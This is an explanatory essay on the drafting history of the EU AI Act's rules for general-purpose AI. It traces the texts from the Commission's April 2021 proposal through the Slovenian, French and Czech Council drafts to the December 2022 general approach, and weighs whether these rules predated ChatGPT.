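# Did the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI predate ChatGPT?

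## The Commission's April 2021 proposal and its gap on general-purpose AI

The AI Act is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 21 April 2021, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024. Part of it covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. These models can draft a letter, translate a contract or write a program, and other firms build them into their own products. Did the EU begin work on these rules before ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022?

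Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, writes that people had noticed the proposal's gap on general-purpose AI by August 2021. He is replying to critics who say that ChatGPT surprised the negotiators, and that they then rushed rules for it into a law meant for something else. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, give the critics' first claim some support, writing that the popularity of ChatGPT and similar systems surprised EU legislators in 2023.

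The answer depends on whether one dates the subject's first appearance in the drafts, the member states' first agreement on duties, or the negotiators' design of the rules now in force. The terms also changed between drafts. A model is the trained program itself, and a system is a product built on it. The Council's 2022 texts covered general-purpose AI systems. The Parliament's position of June 2023 covered foundation models, its name for broadly trained models that people can adapt to many tasks. The final Act has rules for general-purpose AI models.

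### How the EU makes a law

Only the Commission can propose an EU law. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council of the European Union, made up of national ministers, must then agree on the same text. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes the procedure as a mixture of formal stages and "informal back-room compromise".

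The presidency of the Council rotates among member states every six months. Slovenia held it in the second half of 2021, France in the first half of 2022 and Czechia in the second. The presidency chairs the meetings where national officials review the proposal, and it rewrites articles to win their support. These redrafts, called presidency compromise texts, are not binding, and the next presidency can discard them.

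Once enough governments accept the wording, the text goes to Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors to the EU, and then to the ministers, who adopt it as the Council's general approach, its negotiating position. Coreper also handles routine business, and the AI Act came before it as early as 15 June 2021 in a procedural note, the Council of the European Union's *Optional consultation of the Committee of the Regions* (2021).

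Parliament meanwhile considers amendments in committee and votes on its own position. Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission then meet in a trilogue to agree on a single text, which Parliament and the Council must each approve. A clause in a presidency text therefore carries much less weight than the same clause in a general approach, and neither is law.

### Risk classes and intended purpose

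Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that much of the proposal's wording came from a 2008 EU decision on product safety. This helps explain the gap on general-purpose AI, because under product-safety law a manufacturer must show before sale that a product with a known use, such as a toy or a lift, is safe for that use.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius sort the proposal's rules into four levels of risk. The top level covered practices that the Commission wanted to ban: two kinds of manipulation, social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, police use of live face recognition and similar techniques in public places. High-risk systems came next, and most of the proposal's articles concerned them. A smaller group, including chatbots, was subject to disclosure requirements. The Commission and the member states would only encourage voluntary codes of conduct for everything else.

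A system could be high-risk because it was part of a product, such as a medical device, that already needed an outside safety check under EU law. It could also be high-risk because its use appeared in Annex III, where the European Commission listed high-risk systems under eight headings: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration and the courts. The provider was whoever developed the system, or had it developed, and marketed it under their own name. Providers had to manage risks over the system's whole life, examine the training data for bias, write technical documentation, keep logs, make human oversight possible and reach a suitable level of accuracy and security. Before selling the system, they had to complete a conformity assessment, which they could carry out themselves for most of Annex III, and afterwards they had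 to report serious incidents.

How the proposal regulated an AI system depended on the system's intended purpose. Article 3 defined this as the use for which the provider intends the system, "including the specific context and conditions of use", as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and documentation.

Uuk illustrates the principle with a tool that screens job applicants and a spam filter. The two may be nearly identical as software, since each classifies texts by whether a person should see them, and an engineer could train both by the same method. But Annex III listed the screening and filtering of job applications, so the maker of the recruitment tool owed the whole list of duties, while the maker of the spam filter owed none.

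This approach suited older machine learning fairly well. Gstrein and colleagues describe traditional models as tied to their task, so each new task needed a newly labelled dataset and a new model. They cite a model that detected brain tumours well in scans from one medical centre but did significantly worse on similar scans from another. A regulator could assess such software mostly from its declared use and setting.

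Developers train a large language model on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. The resulting model can summarise, translate, answer questions and, if a customer tells it to, rank job applications. Gstrein and colleagues observe that such AI fits badly into the risk classes because, by definition, it has no specific purpose that would place it in one of them.

Suppose a developer sells access to such a model and describes it as a tool for working with language. Annex III of the April 2021 text does not list that use, so the model is not high-risk and its developer has none of the duties above. A second company buys access, adds instructions and an interface, and markets the result for recruitment. That product is a high-risk system, and the second company is its provider. The company must therefore examine the training data for bias, although it has never seen the data, and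 document a design that is largely someone else's.

The developer could supply the answers, but no article required it to. The Commission came closest to addressing this in recital 60 of the proposal, where it wrote that third parties, including suppliers of "pre-trained models", should cooperate "as appropriate" with providers. Recitals are part of a law's preamble and help courts interpret its articles, but they create no obligations by themselves.

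Adding language models to Annex III would not have solved this, because the duties depended on a system's intended purpose. Article 15 required a level of accuracy appropriate to that purpose. Article 10 required training data suited to the setting where the provider intended the system to be used, but a model with many uses has no single setting. Article 7 allowed the Commission to add systems to the list later, but only if they were intended for use in one of the eight existing areas.

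The gap was smaller than it sounds, since the law still covered the recruitment tool and made a company responsible for it. But that company was often less able than the model's developer to find or fix a fault, and a fault in a widely used model can appear in every product that relies on it. Uuk makes the same point about models whose risks nobody could understand from a single deployment.

### What the text contained, and which models existed

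The April 2021 proposal had no rules on general-purpose AI. None of the 44 definitions in Article 3 covered it, and no article placed duties on providers of models as distinct from systems. The executive summary of the European Commission's *Impact assessment on a Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which accompanied the proposal, does call AI "an emerging general-purpose technology". But this is economists' term for inventions, such as electricity, that spread through the whole economy, and here it describes AI in general, including spam filters.

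Language models counted as AI under the proposal. Article 3 included "content" among the outputs of an AI system, and the European Parliament's summary of the proposal called the definition "future-proof". Article 52 required providers of systems that interact with people, such as chatbots, to design them so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious from the circumstances. It also required anyone using AI to make deepfakes to disclose this, but the rule covered images, audio and video, not text. The provider of a chatbot like ChatGPT would thus have had to ensure that users knew they were dealing with a machine, but would have had very few other obligations unless it offered the chatbot for one of the uses in Annex III.

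The proposal left out general-purpose AI even though the technology was already publicly known in April 2021. Google had published its language model BERT in 2018 and begun using it in its search engine a year later. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019, at first holding back the full version for fear of misuse. In May 2020 it published GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and could take on a new task from a few examples in the user's request, without retraining. On 11 June 2020 OpenAI began to let selected outside developers build on GPT-3, and by March 2021 it reported more than 300 applications that used the model. Many firms were therefore already building products on a single model, the arrangement that the proposal failed to cover, though the business was still small.

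In its impact assessment, the Commission dates the start of its preparations to 2018, when it set up an advisory group of 52 experts, and describes two years of analysis and talks with academics, businesses, governments and others. Its public consultation on the white paper that preceded the proposal closed on 14 June 2020, three days after OpenAI opened GPT-3 to developers. Most of the evidence therefore came from a time when AI products generally did one thing. The timing only partly excuses the gap, since the Commission still had ten months to take account of GPT-3.

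Uuk writes that the proposal "deliberately focused on applications rather than underlying models" and that it did not fully anticipate models capable of supporting thousands of applications at once. Both are probably true. The Commission chose to regulate uses, and that choice was defensible. But the proposal gives no reason for leaving the developers of general-purpose models with almost no duties, so this looks more like a consequence nobody had worked through. Recital 60 complicates this reading a little, because the drafters evidently knew that firms supplied one another with pre-trained models and settled for cooperation "as appropriate".

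### The warnings of summer 2021

The Commission took public comments on the proposal until 6 August 2021. The *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, came two days before the deadline. Its first recommendation was that the Act should account for the full range of AI's risks, including future ones. Its examples included GPT-3, which had produced sentences associating Muslims with bombs and murder. Such bias is in the model before anyone chooses a use for it, and a company that builds on the model may inherit it without knowing.

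Uuk, now the institute's head of European policy and research, recalls that his organisation was among several that told the Commission its draft did not address general-purpose AI, since such models were not confined to any one high-risk category. He has a stake in this account because he helped to shape the rules, and he wrote it five years later. The position paper is better evidence because it dates from almost sixteen months before ChatGPT and already treats a general-purpose model as a case the law should address.

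Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021), a group of researchers at Cambridge and elsewhere, objected to the fixed list of high-risk uses. They argued in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation* that the list's eight areas were not sufficient and that the way of identifying high-risk systems might need to adapt over time. This criticism of the list's rigidity would have applied to many technologies. It is relevant to general-purpose models because the list could grow only within those eight areas, which left no room for them.

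Outside the consultation, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found a related weakness in the ban on manipulative systems. The ban depended on an intention to distort people's behaviour, which they remarked few vendors would admit to. A vendor could also try to avoid the ban by selling a general-purpose AI system and leaving the customer to reconfigure it. They asked, too, how the bans would apply when one firm's system classifies people, for instance by emotion, and another firm uses the classification to do harm. They had in mind AI-as-a-service, the renting out of ready-made AI functions, and concluded that the draft "does not rise to this challenge". The recruitment tool raises the same difficulty, because the draft's rules depended on a purpose that might not exist at the relevant point in the supply chain.

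Some respondents wanted a narrower law. The European AI Forum's *Feedback to the European Commission's regulation proposal on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a joint statement by AI associations from seven member states, objected that the definition of AI was already too broad and covered almost any existing or future software. The submissions available in August 2021 included calls both to widen and to narrow the law, with no consensus on how to handle models like GPT-3. The Slovenian presidency made the first attempt to address general-purpose AI in the legal text, in the Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text* (2021) of 29 November.

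## The Slovenian exemption and the French reversal, November 2021 to June 2022

The first provision on general-purpose AI to enter the drafts was an exemption. The Slovenian presidency circulated it on 29 November 2021, a year and a day before ChatGPT came out, in a partial redraft of the proposal. Eighteen of the 27 member states had sent written comments on the first 29 articles, but the presidency had time to rework only the first seven articles, the first three annexes and a few later provisions that depended on them. The changes to later provisions included a new Article 52a on general-purpose AI systems, with its own title and a matching recital, 70a.

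### What Article 52a did

In recital 70a, the Council of the EU described general-purpose AI systems as those "able to perform generally applicable functions". Its examples were image and speech recognition, audio and video generation, pattern detection, question answering and translation. GPT-3 could already do the last two, but an ordinary speech recogniser counted as general-purpose just as much as GPT-3 did. The same redraft added the term "generative AI systems" to the Act's definition of AI, and recital 6 listed text, video and images as examples of their output. National officials therefore had a draft that covered text-generating AI a year before ChatGPT, though only as one item among several.

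Article 52a had four paragraphs. Under the first, marketing or using a general-purpose system did not by itself bring that system under the Act. The second treated anyone who marketed such a system under their own name for a purpose that the Act regulated, or who used it for one, as a provider. The third did the same for anyone who built the system into a regulated product, with or without modifying the system. The fourth applied these rules to open-source systems too. The presidency justified the rules in the recital by stating that a general-purpose system has no intended purpose, the concept on which the Act's risk classes depended.

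In the earlier example, the developer who sells access to a language model would have had no duties under Article 52a, and the company that turns it into a tool for ranking job applicants would have had all the duties for high-risk systems. This was already the likely result under the Commission's proposal, so the article mostly made an existing gap official. It went further in one respect, because its second paragraph also covered people who merely used a general-purpose system. An employer who gave the applications straight to the language model would therefore have become a provider too, with the same duties. The presidency wrote in the recital that developers should cooperate "as appropriate" with such providers, much as the Commission had in recital 60, but again no article required them to.

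The Slovenian presidency had given its reasons a week earlier in a progress report to Coreper, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). It argued that when a firm builds general-purpose technology into another system, the technology's developer may have little or no influence over whether that system complies with the Act, so whoever specifies the purpose should count as the provider.

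That argument is fair for some of the duties, since only the recruitment company can decide who checks the rankings before anyone rejects an applicant. It is weak for the duties on training data and technical documentation, because the recruitment company has almost no influence over either and the developer has most of it. The presidency seems to have considered the matter unsettled, as the report listed the division of responsibilities among the issues still open. Several member states had pointed out that providers carried most of the obligations, although the boundaries between firms in an AI supply chain are often unclear.

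The Slovenian presidency had noticed general-purpose AI (GPAI) by 2021, and its text gave these systems their own title. Its first response, however, was to exempt their developers. Uuk writes that Slovenia "floated the idea that GPAI might need its own treatment", which is true but leaves out the exemption.

### Reactions to the exemption

Readers at the time broadly understood this. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), a note from a European think tank on digital policy, has the same date as the draft. The law firm Sidley, in *EU Council Publishes Changes to Artificial Intelligence Act Proposal*, also told businesses that general-purpose systems would be outside the Act, but did not mention that they would be covered once someone gave them a regulated purpose.

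A week after the draft, Malgieri and Tiani (2021), in *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act*, objected that a system with only the potential for risky uses, like many that large technology companies develop, would escape the law until somebody used it that way. They granted that developers would gain clarity and have fewer burdens, but worried about a slide towards "protection gaps and fewer design duties". The loss of design duties matters more, because a developer chooses its data and training methods before it has any customers. A law that begins with the customer can affect those choices only indirectly, through whatever contract terms the customer can obtain.

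Kazim, Güçlütürk and colleagues (2022), in *Proposed EU AI Act—Presidency compromise text*, welcomed the exemption because they found it difficult to see how anyone could assess a system's potential for harm without considering what people use it for. But they called the drafting confusing. No article defined a general-purpose system, and the recital's list was broad enough to include generative adversarial networks, a technique for making deepfakes, which they did not regard as general-purpose. They also observed that developers build almost every controversial system on a general-purpose one, so they wanted general-purpose systems to be monitored throughout their life and suggested that these systems "may be the correct regulatory point".

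Four of the eight authors worked at Holistic AI, a company that sells AI auditing, so they had some commercial interest in more checks. Their point about where to regulate is still good, but it is in tension with their welcoming the exemption. If most of the risk comes from the shared system, the law has to apply to its developer in some way, even though the eventual use is unknown. The French presidency tried to do this two months after they submitted the article.

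### Articles 4a to 4c

National officials in the Council's Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society went through the Slovenian text in detail on 11 January 2022. France, which by then held the Council presidency, spent the spring redrafting the rest of the law and turned to general-purpose AI near the end. On 13 May it circulated document 9029/22, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022). The document replaced Article 52a with Articles 4a to 4c, near the front of the Act and before the banned practices.

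The presidency also moved the definition from the recital into Article 3. A general-purpose AI system was now one that its provider intends to perform generally applicable functions, with much the same examples as before, and that people may use in many contexts and build into many other systems. The definition still covered open-source systems, but it now depended on what the provider intended a system to do, whereas the Slovenian wording had depended on what the system could do.

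Article 4b applied to any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as a component of one. That describes nearly all of them. The system had to meet many of the high-risk requirements before it went on the market, whether or not anyone had yet given it a high-risk use. The presidency did not carry over every duty:

| Duty for high-risk systems | Extended to general-purpose systems in May 2022? |
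|---|---|
| Risk management | Yes |
| Checks on training data | Yes |
| Technical documentation | Yes, kept for ten years |
| Automatic logging | No |
| Instructions for use | Yes, in most respects |
| Design for human oversight | No |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Yes |
| Quality management system | No |
| Conformity assessment before sale | Yes, by the provider itself |
| Registration in an EU database | Yes |
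| Correction or withdrawal of faulty systems | Yes |
| Monitoring after sale | Yes |
| Reporting of serious incidents | No |

Article 4a left the Act's bans and disclosure rules in place for these systems. Developers outside the EU needed a representative there if they had no importer. Article 4b required developers to give firms that built high-risk systems on their work, such as the recruitment company, the information they needed to comply, subject to protection for trade secrets. The cooperation described in the earlier recitals had not been mandatory.

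The difficulty Kazim and colleagues raised remained, because the high-risk requirements refer repeatedly to an intended purpose. The presidency dealt with it by interpreting the intended purpose of a general-purpose system as its possible use as a high-risk system or as part of one. This works on paper, but complying would have been an enormous task. A language model can rank job applicants, mark exams and look up case law for a judge, and its developer would have had to consider risks, data and accuracy for each use. The only relief was that developers could take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art".

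Article 4c was one of two exemptions from Article 4b. It applied to a developer that explicitly excluded high-risk uses in its instructions or accompanying information. The developer had to do so in good faith, and the exclusion failed if it had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. If it learned of statistically significant trends of misuse, it had to take all necessary measures to prevent more. The draft didn't specify how strictly a regulator should read the condition about misuse, and the scope of the exemption depended on that. A loose reading would have freed a developer from every duty in the table if it added one sentence to its terms of use, while a strict reading would have made the exemption useless to the maker of any popular language model, since some customers always ignore the terms.

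An addition to Article 55a also exempted micro, small and medium-sized enterprises from Article 4b. EU law generally puts firms in that class if they have fewer than 250 staff and limited turnover or assets. A start-up with a very capable model could therefore have had no obligations under Article 4b, while a large company with a modest translation system had to meet all of its requirements.

The presidency's reasons, which were about fairness between companies, help explain this. In its covering note, it said it wanted a better balance of obligations between the providers of general-purpose systems and the providers of high-risk systems who might use them. It also wanted responsibility divided fairly along the value chain, the series of firms that contribute to a finished AI product. Its progress report of 16 May, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament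 and of the Council* (2022), adds a "level playing field" and trust in AI to these reasons. The presidency thought general-purpose providers had most of the knowledge but none of the duties, so it moved some of the duties to them. It did not argue in either document that large models were dangerous in themselves.

Six and a half months before ChatGPT's release, the Council's presidency had gone from exempting the developers of general-purpose AI to regulating them. Uuk writes that France "advanced a proposal to treat GPAI models independently from other AI systems", which is right about the direction of the change but inaccurate in two details. The French articles governed systems, and included pre-trained models only as one form in which a provider might supply a system. Article 4b applied to systems supplied in that form, even if the customer was going to fine-tune the model, that is, train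 it further for their own task. The rules would therefore have covered much of what people now call a general-purpose model, but the model was not yet a legal category. The treatment was also not very independent, since the presidency took most of the requirements from the high-risk chapter and applied them because of possible high-risk uses. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) is closer to the text in describing a subset of the existing value-chain obligations.

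### The meetings of 17 May and 17 June

Officials discussed the new articles in the working party on 17 May, four days after the date on the draft, according to *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*, a report by the Brussels news agency Agence Europe. The presidency had asked delegations only to examine the proposed changes, so the meeting did not commit any government to them.

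The French progress report for the ministers' meeting on 3 June lists outstanding issues ranging from the definition of AI to police use, but does not mention general-purpose systems. The report is dated 16 May, the day before the discussion, so the omission is hardly evidence that the member states were content.

France then combined its partial drafts into one text, document 10069/22, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), dated 15 June. Articles 4a to 4c were almost unchanged. The instructions for a general-purpose system no longer had to describe human oversight measures, which was logical, as the oversight requirement did not apply. France also added a sentence to the recital saying that such systems may be high-risk systems by themselves or components of other high-risk systems. Member states discussed the text on 17 June, according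 to Agence Europe's *French Presidency of EU Council clarifies possibilities of use for biometric recognition*. The presidency had asked them to take note of the text and focus mainly on other changes, including a shorter article on regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test AI under official supervision.

This was the first complete compromise text on the Act, according to the chronology in the Council of the EU's *Fourth Presidency compromise text* (2022). It contained duties for developers of general-purpose AI, though it was still only a presidency text. Czechia chose to start from it. In an options paper for the working party's meeting on 5 July, the Council of the EU (2022) invited delegations to base their comments on document 10069/22.

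## The Czech texts and the Council's general approach, July to December 2022

At first, the Czech presidency did not reopen the French articles on general-purpose AI. For the working party's meeting on 5 July, it asked governments about four other disputes: the definition of AI, the classification of high-risk systems, governance and enforcement, and the exclusion of national security. It wrote the most popular answers into a second compromise text, which officials discussed on 20 July, and gave governments until 2 September to comment in writing on the whole draft.

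The presidency used those comments to prepare a third text, which it issued in two parts. It left Articles 4a to 4c for the second part, which it released on 23 September. The Council of the EU does not explain the delay in its cover note, but Article 4b had changed a great deal.

### The change of 23 September

The French text directly required developers of general-purpose systems with possible high-risk uses to meet some of the high-risk requirements. The Czech presidency proposed that the Commission first adopt an implementing act, a detailed rule that the Commission makes under an existing law, subject to a committee vote by member states. The act would set out how the requirements applied to general-purpose systems, and developers would not have to meet them before then. Open Future's *New Czech presidency compromise proposal* (2022), a note dated the same day as the draft, highlights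 this change and adds that general-purpose systems remained within the law. Agence Europe's *Czech Presidency of EU Council specifies European Commission's means of action* reports that the new version was on the working party's agenda for 29 September.

The Czech presidency's stated reason was that general-purpose AI needed tailored requirements that took account of technical feasibility and market changes. This was a reasonable response to the main weakness of the French text, which required developers to treat every possible high-risk use as the intended purpose. The Commission might instead work out, for example, what an accuracy test should measure when a model has no fixed task.

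By November the Council of the EU had given a second reason in its note to ministers, saying that member states would be "properly involved" and would "keep the final say". National officials vote on implementing acts and Parliament does not, so governments could accept the principle of regulating general-purpose AI without yet accepting any particular burden on their own companies. This probably made agreement easier, but it also postponed the hardest part of the work, which was deciding what those burdens would be.

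The September draft also named "generative AI systems", and its recital 6 gave text, video and images as examples of their output. Slovenia had introduced the term ten months earlier, and it had stayed in the drafts over the summer. Italy's comments on the July text, in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text for Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), reproduce the recital. Italy wanted to add the word "platform" but left the reference to generative AI unchanged.

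The term created no duties of its own, and the drafters did not connect it to the rules on general-purpose AI. Their definition of a general-purpose system listed audio and video generation as examples, but not text generation.

### The articles as agreed

The presidency circulated a fourth text on 19 October. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2022) reported that the presidency sent out the final version on 11 November, after two more meetings. That version, in document 14954/22, went to ministers two weeks later.

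Article 3(1b) keeps the French definition of a general-purpose AI system, which depends on the functions the provider intends and includes open-source software. It has no threshold for size or capability, so the largest language model and a small translation program have the same legal status.

Article 4a limits the duties on general-purpose AI systems to those in Article 4b, though the bans, disclosure rules, sandbox rules and voluntary codes of conduct still apply. Its second paragraph keeps the French rule on pre-trained models and fine-tuning, so a developer could not escape the duties by arguing that it had sold an unfinished product.

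The first of Article 4b's six paragraphs has the same wide scope as in the French text, but a system must meet the high-risk requirements only once the implementing acts apply. The Commission must adopt those acts within 18 months of the law's entry into force. The article has no fallback for a missed deadline, so a delay by the Commission would also have delayed developers' duties.

On paper, the requirements in the agreed text were wider than the French ones, which Bitkom (2022), the German digital industry's association, listed article by article in a position paper of 11 November. The agreed text refers to the whole chapter, including automatic logging and human oversight, which France had left out. According to the cover note to ministers, however, only "certain requirements" would apply. Both can be right, because the Commission could "specify and adapt" the requirements and might have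 dropped some of them, though nobody could know in November 2022 which ones.

The cover note and Article 4b also differ on what the Commission must do before acting. According to the note, the Commission would act after a consultation and a "detailed impact assessment", but the article requires neither. Recital 86 asks the Commission to consult experts or the public "as appropriate", which is much weaker than what ministers read in the note.

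The second paragraph of Article 4b keeps the provider's other obligations from the French text, such as registration, but they too do not apply until the implementing acts are in place. Under the third paragraph, providers still assess their own compliance by checking their technical documentation against the requirements and confirming that their design process matches it. The fourth paragraph keeps the ten-year rule for that documentation.

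The fifth paragraph still requires the developer to inform firms that build high-risk products on its system. The Commission may adopt further implementing acts on what developers must share. The drafters did not tie this duty to the date of those acts, so as worded it would have applied as soon as the law did, before the high-risk requirements. The sixth paragraph keeps the French reading, in which "intended purpose" means any possible high-risk use.

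Article 4c still exempted a developer from these obligations if it excluded every high-risk use in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. The Czech presidency changed only what a developer had to do when misuse occurred. The French text had required a response to "statistically significant trends". Under the Czech text, a developer that detected misuse, or heard of it from someone else, had to take necessary and proportionate measures, depending on the scale of the misuse and the seriousness of the risk. This is easier to apply because a regulator no longer has to show a statistical trend, and one serious report could be enough to require action.

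The exception remained the weakest part of the text. AlgorithmWatch (2023), a non-profit that studies automated decision-making, later objected that Article 4c let providers exclude responsibility unilaterally, even though they can often dictate contract terms to their customers. The good-faith condition partly addresses this objection. But the provider is the first to judge its own good faith, and the draft has no procedure for checking that judgement before the system goes on sale.

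Small firms kept their exemption from Article 4b. The presidency had noticed in September that a large company could exploit the exemption by working through a small one. It amended Article 55a to deny the exemption to firms with partner or linked enterprises, roughly those tied to another company by a large shareholding or by control.

### One product under four texts

In the earlier example, a recruitment company builds a tool for screening job applicants on a language model that another firm developed and sells access to. In all four texts, the recruitment company is the provider of a high-risk system and has the full set of duties, but the developer's position changes.

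| Text | What the developer of the model owes | What the recruitment company owes |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | No high-risk duties; a recital encourages cooperation | All the duties of a high-risk provider |
| Slovenian, November 2021 | Nothing, by express exemption; a recital encourages cooperation | The same |
| French, May 2022 | Most of the high-risk requirements, and information for the recruitment company | The same, with information from the developer |
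| Czech, as agreed in November 2022 | Information for the recruitment company; the high-risk requirements later, as the Commission adapts them | The same, with information from the developer |

Suppose the model ranked women lower for engineering jobs because of patterns in its training data. The Commission's and the Slovenian texts would have required the recruitment company to find and deal with the fault. It could have adjusted its instructions to the model, filtered the results or changed supplier, but it could not have retrained the model. The French text would have required the developer to examine the data for such bias before selling access. The Czech text would have imposed that duty on the developer only after the implementing act applied, and in whatever form the Commission chose. Until then, the recruitment company could have asked the developer what was in the data, but could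 not have insisted on better data.

If the developer's terms of use forbid high-risk uses, Article 4c frees the developer from Article 4b, including the duty to inform. A recruitment company that ignores the terms is still the provider of a high-risk system, but it has no claim to the developer's help. Once the developer learns what the company is doing, it has to act, for example by cutting off access. If the developer knew from the start that many customers wanted the model for recruitment, it would have trouble justifying the exclusion.

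The agreed text also added an exception that could take the tool itself out of the high-risk class. Article 6(3) excludes systems whose output is "purely accessory" to a decision and therefore unlikely to create a significant risk. A program that only puts applications into a standard layout might qualify, but one that decides which applicants a recruiter sees first almost certainly would not.

### Industry objections before ChatGPT

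While the Council was still drafting these articles, ten industry associations urged the EU institutions to reject the proposals on general-purpose AI altogether. They issued their joint statement on 27 September, four days after the Czech change. BSA (2022), which represents business software companies and led the effort, argued that the proposals would abandon regulation by degree of risk, burden low-risk AI with "virtually impossible and retroactive obligations", harm open-source development and slow the adoption of AI in Europe.

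On 30 November, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, the European employers' federation BusinessEurope (2022) published a statement on the draft then on its way to ministers. The statement can hardly have been a reaction to ChatGPT. The federation praised the Council's work on the definition of AI but wrote that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach". It noted that the Commission had not included the subject, warned that Europe could lose access to some systems, and asked for an impact assessment covering how responsibility and information should be shared along the supply chain.

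The argument about risk has some force. The Act was meant to match duties to uses, but Article 4b applied to nearly every general-purpose system because some customer might use it for a high-risk purpose. A developer whose customers only summarised meeting notes would have started with the same duties as one whose customers screened job applicants. However, the associations had an interest in lighter rules, and their preferred outcome would have left the recruitment company responsible for data it had never seen.

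Bitkom's *Comment on the Council's General Approach* (14 December 2022) again opposed including general-purpose AI and objected to leaving the requirements to later implementing acts. It accepted, however, that the law should guarantee enough cooperation along the value chain for the final provider to comply. Such cooperation would have helped the recruitment company write its documentation, but the developer would only have had to describe its training data, not improve it.

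These documents are good evidence on timing, whatever the merits of their arguments. Two months before ChatGPT's release, ten associations drafted a joint statement against the provision, which they would not have done if nobody had expected the provision to pass. BusinessEurope also complained of haste, writing that "more could have been done if time allowed". It was referring to the Council's work on the whole Act, under a timetable the Czech presidency had set before ChatGPT came out.

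### Agreement in November, adoption in December

| Date in 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 November | Coreper unanimously agrees to the text |
| 25 November | Coreper's note to ministers sets out the text in document 14954/22 |
| 30 November | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 6 December | Ministers adopt the Council's general approach |

At the time, Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* listed general-purpose AI among the points on which member states had agreed. The ambassadors had thus accepted duties for its developers twelve days before ChatGPT came out. The Council had no formal position until ministers adopted one six days after the release, but the evidence suggests that nobody rewrote the articles in between. Coreper sent the presidency's text to ministers "without any changes". The adopted version, the Council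 of the EU's *Vorschlag für eine Verordnung des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates* (2022), gives document 14954/22 as its predecessor and has the same wording on generative AI in recital 6. AlgorithmWatch's criticism of Article 4c refers to this version, so the exception survived as well.

The Council of the EU's press release of 6 December (*Council of EU*, 2022) describes the provisions on general-purpose AI in almost the same words as the note of 25 November. It does not mention ChatGPT or chatbots. Ivan Bartoš, the Czech minister responsible for digital policy, spoke of "a delicate balance" between innovation and fundamental rights. A later Council note records that the adoption was unanimous.

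Table.Media's *AI Act still about details* (2022) reported after the Coreper meeting that Germany had agreed to the text but still hoped for adjustments. In a statement for the minutes, which the Council of the EU circulated on 25 November, the German government said that "certain aspects" needed improvement, without naming them, and referred to its written comments of 8 November.

The best account of the comments is in *Tech Brief* (2023) by EURACTIV, a Brussels news outlet that obtained several German documents. In October Germany asked for changes to the high-risk classification and to the rules on workplace AI, predictive policing, biometrics and emotion recognition, mostly in the direction Parliament favoured. It repeated these points in November and in an internal paper of 2 December. The later documents added general-purpose AI, military algorithms and overlaps with other laws. Germany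 wanted the requirements to be predictable, relevant and proportionate, and feared that uncertainty would make firms delay investment.

General-purpose AI was therefore one of Germany's many concerns, and it came up late. EURACTIV does not separate the November comments from the December paper, so it is unclear whether the reservation of 25 November already covered general-purpose AI. If it did, Germany was worried about the burden on developers and the vagueness of the rules, much as Bitkom was. Austria also made a statement for the minutes, the *AT Protokollerklärung*, in which it accepted the text as an overall compromise.

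The Council now had a negotiating position, but it could not begin the trilogue until Parliament had one too. Parliament's two lead committees planned to vote in the first quarter of 2023.

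## What was added after ChatGPT, and the charge that it was rushed

Parliament's two lead committees missed their target of early 2023. On 11 May they voted by 84 to 7 for a draft with what Parliament's press release called "tailor-made regimes" for general-purpose AI and foundation models. The Council's text had no such rules for models. Critics who say the EU legislated in a hurry are mainly referring to these rules and how negotiators revised them that autumn.

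### The charge and the reply

Gabriele Mazzini, who led the Commission team that drafted the 2021 proposal, criticised how the rules on general-purpose AI were added in an interview with the Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* on 12 September 2025. Silicon Continent's blog article *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* quotes the interview in English. By his account, ChatGPT appeared a week before the Council finished its draft, creating "enormous time pressure" and feeding "apocalyptic scenarios". The terms of the Commission and Parliament were due to end in 2024, and "everyone was keen to pass a law fast". He said lawmakers therefore added a section on general-purpose models to an almost finished law instead of preparing a separate one, and did not adapt the risk classes to such models.

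Mazzini had already told a Taiwanese magazine that the chapter on general-purpose AI models "would never have existed" without ChatGPT, according to TVBS News' *AI rules too ambiguous, says architect of EU’s AI Act*. This may be literally true, because that chapter is about models and the Council's 2022 text was about systems. But readers could easily take it to mean that the EU had no plans for general-purpose AI before ChatGPT, even though the ambassadors had accepted duties for developers twelve days before its release. Mazzini's *EU AI Act* (2025), the slides for a talk in Zurich, could be misread in the same way, because it lists "regulation of foundation models" among the trends in Parliament's position and nothing on general-purpose AI under the Council's.

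Mazzini stayed at the Commission until July 2024, so he is a strong witness to the pressure. He is less neutral on the remedy, because the proposal with the gap was his. He also dislikes most of what the other institutions added. In Spence's *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, he complains that Parliament and the Council kept adding to the law when they should have refined it.

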